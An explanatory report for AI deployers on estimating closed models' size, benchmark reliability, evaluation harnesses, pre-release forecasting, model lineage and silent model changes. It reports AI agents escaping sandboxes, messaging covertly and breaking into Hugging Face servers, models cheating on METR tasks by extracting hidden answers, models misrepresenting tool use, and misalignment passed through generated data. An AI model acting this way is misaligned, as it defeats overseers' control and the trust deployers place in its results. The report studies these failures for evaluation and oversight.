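Ellis and colleagues evaluated NightVision on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Its width estimates were off by 23% on average. They were exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. The errors compound in the later steps, and for models of about 4 to 30 billion parameters, the final parameter count was off by about 65% on average. A typical estimate for a 20-billion-parameter model might therefore be 7 billion or 33 billion. For models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, the errors in depth and size were often above 100%.

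The team could run these models itself, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a commercial service. The timing step assumes that the unknown model runs on a comparable system, or that the investigator can correct for the difference. It also assumes a familiar design, and one model family, Qwen 3.5, needed a different *β*. A provider could defeat the method by withholding probabilities altogether or by making response times less informative.

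Cost is another obstacle. NightVision typically needs about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost about $280,000 at the $0.70 per million that Mistral charges for input to Large 4. A rival laboratory or an intelligence agency might pay this, but the insurer's vendor would not.

### Estimating from memorized texts

A cheaper method uses only the text a model produces. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) starts from the fact that nearly every large training set contains famous works such as *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution. Larger models memorize more of them. Nikolić gave each model fragments of six lengths from 37 such texts and recorded how often it supplied the correct next word. He used four obscure recent texts as a baseline for how well each model guesses words in general.

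This produced 444 measurements per model. Nikolić used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best separates a set of models, to reduce them to one score, *z* (unrelated to the logits above). He then fitted a curve to 19 dense open-weight models with between 8 and 405 billion parameters:

size in billions ≈ 41.18 × e^(0.62*z*)

Each additional point of *z* thus multiplies the estimated size by about 1.9. The curve accounts for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of size (R² = 0.95). When he left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the other 18, every estimate was within a factor of two.

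A second test checks whether one model is reliably better than another across the texts. When the test indicated that one dense model was larger than another, it was right about 90% of the time.

The approach assumes that the famous texts are about equally common in every developer's training data. Nikolić supports this by showing that the same texts are easy or hard for models of all kinds, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. But a developer that removed duplicates unusually thoroughly, or gave extra weight to books, could change its model's accuracy on all 37 texts without changing their order, and the rank correlation would not detect this. The approach also assumes that size affects memorization more than the length of training or any other factor. The good fit supports this for the 19 models, but closed models may differ.

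Nikolić claims only lower bounds, mainly because of mixture-of-experts models. Such a model uses a fraction of its parameters for each token, so it generally retains less information than a dense model with the same total. His curve will therefore usually underestimate its size, by an unknown amount. As a precaution, he halves the curve's estimate. His lower bound is the larger of that halved figure and the size of the largest dense model that the target reliably outperforms.

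He checked the procedure on 16 open mixture-of-experts models and then applied it to 21 closed ones. A few results from each group:

| Model | Inferred minimum, billions of parameters | Actual total, billions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 405 | 1,000 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 111 | 1,000 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 143 | 675 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 151 | 176 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | Undisclosed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 405 | Undisclosed |
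| GPT-5.3 Chat | 217 | Undisclosed |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 | Undisclosed |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12 | Undisclosed |

All 16 minimums were correct, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. They are also not guaranteed to be correct. The curve put WizardLM-2 at 302 billion parameters when it actually has 176 billion, so its minimum was correct only because the estimate was halved.

Nikolić concludes from the estimates for closed models that Google and Anthropic have been building much larger models, while OpenAI has kept its flagships near a size limit and improved them in other ways. The evidence for this is thin. MiMo-V2-Pro and Kimi K2.5 are equally large, but the estimated minimum size of one is almost four times that of the other. GPT-5.4 has the same minimum as MiMo-V2-Pro, so it could have anywhere from 111 billion parameters to well over a trillion. The order within a single company's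 range is more believable. Opus comes out larger than Sonnet, and Sonnet larger than Haiku, as their prices would suggest. No developer has confirmed any of the figures.

The method fails for models that specialize heavily in a field such as programming, because they may no longer be able to reproduce famous texts such as Shakespeare's. It also fails if the developer trains the model not to reproduce such texts, or if customers can't switch off its step-by-step reasoning. Nikolić had to leave out Google's Gemini Pro models for the last reason.

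Li's method, which asks 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, works on models that always reason. Li calibrated it on 93 open-weight models, with an R² of 0.91, and gives a range of about threefold in either direction. Nikolić compares Li's estimate of 137 billion parameters for one of OpenAI's mini models with his own minimum of 12 billion. These figures are compatible in principle, since one is an estimate and the other a lower bound. But the methods disagree about whether Anthropic's Haiku grew or shrank between versions 3.5 and 4.5. Nikolić attributes the disagreement to a penalty that Li applied to wrong answers. The current version of Li's paper omits the penalty, so the comparison may be out of date.

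### Would the number change a deployer's decisions?

Outsiders can sometimes tell that a closed model is probably above a certain size, but they can't tell how large it is. Whether not knowing the parameter count is an operational risk depends on what the deployer would use it for.

The parameter count would be of little use to a customer who pays by the token. Suppose the insurer's tool handles 1,000 claims a week, reading 2,000 tokens and writing 100 for each. At Large 4's prices of $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, the weekly bill is about $1.60, which the insurer can calculate without knowing the count. A very large customer might want the count to judge whether a provider is selling below cost and likely to raise its prices, but a contract that fixes the price would protect that customer better.

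The parameter count matters most to an organization that wants to run a model itself, because it helps determine whether the model needs one processor or eight. At the insurer's volume, it would pay for machines that sat idle nearly all week, because the weights have to stay in memory however few claims arrive. Anyone able to self-host a model has its weights, and can therefore find the count. The vendor's inventory should list the count and numerical precision of the open-weight fallback, since a fallback that needs four data-center processors is useless in an emergency if the vendor hasn't reserved them.

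Researchers have more reason than buyers to want an undisclosed parameter count. As Nikolić points out, nobody can tell whether a closed model beats an open one because of better methods or because it is bigger. That makes it harder to forecast progress or to judge which methods work. A buyer choosing between two claims tools doesn't have to explain why one performs better, because it can directly measure each tool's accuracy on settled claims, speed and price.

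The count would also not change the insurer's safeguards, such as its tests on settled claims and its limit on payments. A sudden drop in size could reveal that a provider had substituted a cheaper model, but the estimates are too imprecise to detect most substitutions, and quantization can alter a model's behavior without changing the count.

A hidden parameter count is a weak example of opacity as an operational risk. It is hard to think of a case in which an insurer would lose money from not knowing a closed model's size and could not have prevented the loss by testing. A vendor with any bargaining power over the laboratory would do better to use it to get notice of model changes than to learn the parameter count.

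## How well can a model's capabilities be known before it is used?

Buyers comparing models usually start with benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading answers, and the score is normally the share of tasks a model gets right.

SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 programming problems. Each is based on a reported issue that the developers of an open-source program later resolved. The model gets the report and the program's code from before the fix, and has to write its own. Software then runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while the other checks that everything else still works. The model earns the point only if its code passes both sets.

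A score of 60% means that the model's code passed the tests on 60% of these problems, not that the code was good enough to use. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into a program) to review 296 AI-written fixes for three of the programs, along with 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers didn't know which were which, and they approved only 68% of the human-written fixes. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't resolve the issue. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each with no feedback, so newer models working with a programmer might do much better.

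### Test questions in the training data

If a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data, the model can recall answers instead of working them out. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems it has never encountered, but a fifth of the benchmark was in its training data and it gets 95% of that fifth right. It will score 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 67%, but it will still solve only 60% of a deployer's new problems. A model that solves 65% and had none of the benchmark in its training data would rank lower, even though it would solve more of the deployer's problems and be the better purchase.

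Models may have seen the problems in SWE-bench Verified during training, because the problems and their solutions are in public repositories that many model developers use as training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes how the company found overlap between the benchmark and training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a specific parameter name that the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the name and the software version that introduced the parameter.

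OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark, for up to 15 rounds each. For some problems, each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description, and Gemini did so when given only a problem's ID.

This is good evidence that all three models had trained on some of the problems. OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so the evidence doesn't show how many problems the models had trained on or how much this raised their scores. A developer could search its own training data for the questions, but none of the 13 companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index publishes the results of such a search.

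### Flawed tests

The same audit found faults that lower scores. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

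These percentages apply only to a difficult subset of the benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the full 500, but OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems outside the subset. If nobody could pass those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. Faulty tests also give a greater advantage to a model that has trained on the answers, because it can satisfy requirements that no one could guess. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

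METR found less evidence of faulty tests. Its maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix on only one problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding because OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct fix, whereas METR counted correct fixes that the tests did reject. A model's code can be wrong even when the test it fails is faulty.

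In February OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The other 445 tasks did not get this review, so the true number could be higher.

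Some tests in SWE-bench Pro are so strict that they fail correct solutions, which lowers a model's score, and others check so little that they pass incomplete ones, which raises it. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and only those would score 70%, so at least 10 points of that 80.3% came from broken tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

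OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so an audit by an organization with no model to sell would carry more weight. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models despite their faults, and a lead of 30 points probably reflects a real difference in ability, though a lead of three points might not.

### The software around the model

A benchmark tests a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, carries out its actions and decides how much of the history it can use. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of puzzle games without instructions. The model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives the model's scores with two harnesses, published on the same day:

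| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores with the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. The model scored higher with the second harness and no extra reasoning than with the first harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

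The difference is largely due to memory. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it generated to a sixth.

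ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing scores across the two is misleading. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison.

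The vendor wrote its own harness for the insurer's tool, so neither kind of score describes the tool. Memory between steps hardly matters for a one-page claim for a broken windshield, but on a disputed injury claim with months of letters, a harness that drops the earliest letters could make a very good model perform badly. The vendor could find and fix that problem without learning anything about how the laboratory trained the model.

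### Deciding what counts as success

Even with the harness fixed, a result can depend heavily on the scoring rules. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon" on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it does not measure how long the model can run.

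GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

- **Counting them as failures** gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
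- **Leaving them out** gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- **Counting them as successes** gave more than 270 hours.

Counting the cheating attempts as failures may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

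An insurer would want the first rule, because a tool that gets a claim approved by inventing a missing repair date has failed, even if the file looks complete.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. The models ran as agents, meaning each could take a long series of actions with software tools. They worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to be sealed off from other systems. OpenAI's staff had assumed that the agents couldn't reach the internet or communicate with each other.

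Both assumptions were wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used an internal software-installation service to leave messages for one another and to get onto the internet. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI also gave three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, access to its records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

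Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in this evaluation had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up in the messages. Agents soon found a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly a search for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the break-in could not have improved any scores.

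Testing each agent separately would have understated what the agents could do together. Wijk and colleagues believe a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the same results, even given a long time.

The incident is poor evidence for the benefits of disclosure, because OpenAI had the weights, the training records and the agents' written reasoning and still didn't foresee the attack, despite warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Another team had noticed the messages a month earlier. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' reasoning but wasn't using it on these evaluations. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

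The agents ran with reduced safeguards, and the model behind most of the activity was for internal research only, so customers were not using these models under the same conditions. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also built a test of whether a model goes beyond what it is allowed to do when given a difficult or impossible task. By the company's own figures, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so a perfect result is weak evidence about other kinds of failure.

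### Testing on the deployer's own cases

A test on the insurer's settled claims avoids several problems with public benchmarks. The claims are private, so they are unlikely to be in the model's training data. The test runs them through the vendor's actual software, and the insurer decides what counts as a mistake.

But the insurer's past decisions may be wrong. The maintainers in METR's study rejected nearly a third of the human fixes their projects had once accepted, and adjusters probably disagree with each other too. The insurer could have its adjusters re-decide 200 old claims without seeing the original outcomes. If they match the original decision 90% of the time, a tool that matches it 88% of the time does about as well as they do. A 99% match would be suspicious, because someone may have left the outcome in the file.

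The insurer should also include some claims that nobody could decide from the documents, because impossible tasks led to much of the worst behavior in the Hugging Face incident. The tool should send these claims to an adjuster. Adjusters should read a sample of the tool's explanations as well as count its correct decisions, since maintainers who read code that had passed SWE-bench's tests often found it unusable. Even if the tool makes no errors on thousands of claims, the test only puts an upper limit on its error rate.

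### Do tests predict behavior in use?

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, compared forecasts made from tests with what models did after release. The team took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. An AI grader counted how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about a tool. After the release, the team ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four versions of GPT-5.

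The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. When a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of those 13 cases.

For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate on average than simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, a comparison the team had planned in advance. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. Its advantage was limited to the 11 rates that changed substantially, where it came closer in 8 cases. These are arguably the cases that matter most, because a test is needed mainly to detect changes.

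The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and expect better engineering to reduce them. A more basic limit is that the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

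Models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use and may behave differently, which affects most tests. Replaying real conversations also helps with this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly 100% of tasks in traditional test sets.

The study has some weaknesses as evidence for a deployer. OpenAI was checking its own method, and the same grader labeled the forecasts and the outcomes, so a mistake common to both would not show up. The study excluded traffic from businesses that reach the models through OpenAI's programming interface, which is how the insurer's vendor would reach them. It also measured only misbehavior, so it does not show how often the models were right.

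The method suits the insurer well. Before switching to a new model version, the vendor could run last month's claims through it and have an adjuster review every claim on which the two versions disagree. The method is more accurate with recent cases of the kind the model will handle. When Williams and colleagues started from 100,000 publicly available conversations instead of recent ones from ChatGPT, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

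### Staged release, monitoring and outside evaluators

A deployer can limit the damage from faults its tests miss by introducing a new version gradually. Suppose the insurer sends 5% of its 1,000 weekly claims through the new version, and a fault affects 2% of claims. The chance that the first week's 50 claims include at least one bad decision is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and after two weeks it is 87%. Meanwhile, the fault affects about one claim a week instead of 20. This only works if an adjuster checks all 50 claims, and a fault that affects one claim in 10,000 would almost certainly go undetected.

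Monitoring has to continue after the full release, and somebody has to act on it. The June 27 alert at OpenAI made no difference because the staff who received it let the evaluation continue. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The insurer could adopt a similar rule by naming someone who can switch the tool off and return the claims to adjusters.

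Outside evaluators can examine things a deployer can't. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the model's written reasoning and to information about incidents inside OpenAI. It worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's report. METR says OpenAI did not use this right to change the report's conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

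METR's report also shows how much an evaluation depends on what the evaluator can check. METR found OpenAI's detection and reporting of misbehavior reassuring, partly because of the company's extensive internal monitoring. Less than two weeks later, agents that this monitoring did not cover began exchanging the messages that led to the Hugging Face attack. METR had cautioned that confirming whether such monitoring works would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't normally get before a release. A deployer who relies on an outside evaluation should therefore find out what the evaluator was able to examine.

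## Can a deployer tell which model it is running and where it came from?

To keep relying on a test result, a deployer has to know that it is still running the model it tested. When researchers find a flaw in another model, the deployer also has to know whether its own model was derived from that one. Often its only evidence for either is a product name.

### How models descend from other models

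Pretraining is expensive, so many developers start from a model that someone else has trained. A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models it was built from.

The most common way to make a descendant is fine-tuning. Many developers do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix *W*₀ alone and trains a small correction to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *B* and *A* are two narrow matrices, *r* (the rank) is their width, and *α* is a scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million parameters, while a rank-8 correction to it has about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. Once the developer adds the correction to the original weights, the result is an ordinary model file with no record of which part came from whom.

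Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them, and works best when the models share an ancestor. A merged model has at least two parents, each of which may itself be a merge. Developers can also prune a model by removing some of its layers or units, then train what is left. Distillation trains a new model only on an old one's outputs, without transferring any weights, so the two models can differ in size and design.

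None of these steps leaves a reliable record unless somebody writes one. Fewer than a third of the models on Hugging Face name a base model. A developer can even distill a model unknowingly, by training on purchased or crawled text that includes chatbot output.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, released a programming model called Composer 2. Its launch post did not mention that the model was built on another model. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer called Fynn then found an internal identifier in a response from Cursor's service. The identifier referred to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed it had built Composer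 2 on Kimi K2.5.

In Cursor's defense, Lee Robinson, one of its vice presidents, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership. The dispute was therefore about disclosure rather than theft. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and said that the company would be clearer about provenance in future announcements.

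The share of computing power each company used doesn't show how much of the base model's behavior survives. In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi checkpoint, with 85% of the computing power going into Cursor's own training, according to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026). If Cursor counted the same way both times, its own training rose from about 3 times the base's computing power to about 5.7 times. Both models still started from everything Moonshot had taught Kimi K2.5, including anything taught by mistake.

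A company that uses Composer 2 for routine programming can judge it by the code it writes. But the company would need to know which model Composer 2 was built on if it had promised a client not to use models from certain countries, or if someone found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5. To find out, it would have had to rely on an outsider noticing a stray label that Cursor could easily have removed.

### Traits that pass through generated data

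Distillation can transfer more than a developer intends. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it named the teacher's favorite more often than it had before the fine-tuning. Preferences for trees passed in the same way, and so did misalignment. Students of a teacher that had learned to behave badly sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions.

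The effect depended on the two models having the same base model or closely matched ones. A change that makes a model prefer owls also slightly alters the numbers it produces. Training a student with the same starting weights on those numbers can change its weights in a similar way, so that it also prefers owls. If the student has different starting weights, training on the same numbers changes them in a different way. A developer who knows the lineage of both models can therefore reduce the risk by choosing an unrelated teacher.

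Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is much more fragile than it first appeared. They worked mainly with two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and trained each student on 10,000 lists of numbers. As the rank of the LoRA correction increased, the effect grew stronger and then weaker. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of a LoRA correction.

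The result also depended on the student model's system prompt, or standing instructions. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favorite animals. After training at rank 32 with its default system prompt, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested with no system prompt.

These results make it unlikely that every model trained on another's output inherits its quirks. But LoRA is a common way to fine-tune, and products often run with the same system prompt used in training, so these conditions are not unusual. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI models fine-tuned through the company's own service. Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation applies there, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models.

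Knowing which model generated a dataset also helps investigators identify a hidden bias in it. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, studied the kind of attack that Draganov and colleagues found hard to remove. They converted each answer in a dataset into numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for a clean answer, and looked for the topic closest to the difference. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 when they knew which model the attacker had used to generate the data (the teacher) and 0.46 when they did not, apparently because different teachers express the same bias in different words.

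### Testing for descent from outputs

A fine-tuned model usually still resembles its parent, and an outsider can measure the resemblance. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same short, random prompts and compare the first token that each produces. They avoid prompts like "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue in the same way. The share of prompts on which the suspected derivative and its supposed parent produce the same first token is *μ*.

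Unrelated models also agree on some prompts, so the test needs a baseline. The team measures how often the suspect agrees with each of several control models that are not its ancestors (*μ*₁, *μ*₂ and so on). For each control, the null hypothesis is *μ* ≤ *μᵢ*, meaning the suspect agrees with its supposed parent no more often than with that control. The team concludes that the suspect is a descendant only after rejecting all these hypotheses. A correction for multiple tests keeps the overall chance of a false rejection at 5%.

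Suppose the suspect model's outputs match the supposed parent's on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts and the closest control's on 1,000. If the true match rates were equal, the chance of a gap that large would be less than one in ten million. With 150 prompts and the same percentages (60 matches and 50), the chance would be about 12%, and the test would be inconclusive.

The team tested the method on two collections totaling more than 600 models, mostly from the most popular on Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the models it identified as descendants were correct (precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the true descendants (recall). About 500 prompts were enough when the team replaced random prompts with ones chosen to make the candidate parents disagree.

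Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because a larger sample also detects slight resemblances between models that merely had similar training. The 5% limit covers only mistakes due to chance, not cases where two medical models agree unusually often because both learned from the same textbooks. The choice of controls matters for the same reason. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% in the collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in the more varied one.

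Heavy further training or deliberate disguise can hide a model's true parent, and the team did not test disguise. The largest models it tested had 4 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has a trillion. The results therefore don't show whether the method would have linked Composer 2 to Kimi after Cursor's extra training.

Some other methods are better suited to a developer looking for copies of its own model than to a customer. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the suspect model, but it requires the original model's scores for every possible next token and assumes that nobody has tried to evade the test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests with exact error rates, but running them requires the original model's training data, along with either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several models.

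### Testing for descent from weights

Weights give much stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models started training from independent sets of random numbers. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units whose order is arbitrary, because swapping two of them, along with their connections, would not change any output. Unit 17 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 17 of its parent, but has no particular resemblance to unit 17 of an unrelated model.

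The basic version of the test shuffles one model's units many times and measures its similarity to the other model after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the original order should not tend to score higher than the shuffled ones, and the chance that it outscores all of 999 shuffles is 1 in 1,000. The team also devised a faster calculation that can produce much smaller probabilities without so many shuffles.

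Researchers tested all 210 pairs from a set of 21 models with the Llama 2 design for shared origins, and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. These included pairs with Llemma, which was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was derived from Meta's Llama 2 70B.

Someone can defeat the exact test by fine-tuning a model and then shuffling its units, since shuffling doesn't change the outputs. Zhu and colleagues built another test that matches up the units before comparing them. This test doesn't give exact probabilities, but in their trials it reliably separated related from unrelated models, even after they had retrained whole layers. It can also find shared parts in models of different sizes, and it identified the layers that Meta took from Llama 3.1 8B to initialize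 the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

If a weight test finds that two models are related, it does not show which came first, since both may descend from the same parent. The test can also miss distillation, because a distilled model starts from its own random weights and so counts as independent. But it could detect one of the main conditions for the subliminal effect, which is that the base models match.

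The insurer's vendor could use such a test on its fallback model, which its engineers adjusted two years ago without keeping notes. By comparing the fallback with the likely base models, the vendor could probably identify which one the engineers started from. The test would not recover the data they used for the adjustment.

### When the model changes but the name does not

In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime, and found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Critics pointed out that the first edition of the paper had used only prime numbers, so much of the apparent decline came from the model switching from usually answering yes to usually answering no. This was a change in behavior rather than a loss of mathematical ability, but it would still have broken a program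 that relied on the answers.

Providers can also change a model without customers choosing a new version. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became excessively flattering. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

In September 2025 Anthropic described three overlapping faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers since August, though the company had not replaced the model. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand. The company's evaluations had not detected the decline that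 users were reporting.

Open-weight models also vary between services, because many companies sell access to the same weights and may quantize the model, add instructions or limit which tokens it can choose. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study by TokenRhythm Technologies, classified 36 services that offered either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. Ten of them stored the weights at about 4 bits, documented adding their own instructions, or ignored the customer's setting for randomness. These practices aren't necessarily dishonest, but a deployer who tested the model on one service can't assume it will behave the same on another.

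### Comparing samples of output

A deployer can look for such changes by comparing two collections of answers to the same prompts. Comparing single answers doesn't work, because language models generate tokens partly at random. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned the randomness off and still never got an exact match between the outputs of their own copies of two open models and those of commercial services running the same models. Small differences in hardware and software probably changed at least one token each time.

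Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole distributions instead. Their null hypothesis is that the service and a trusted copy of the model produce every possible answer with the same probability. They take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which the tokens match. The test statistic is

*D* = (average matches between two trusted answers) + (average matches between two answers from the service) − 2 × (average matches between one of each)

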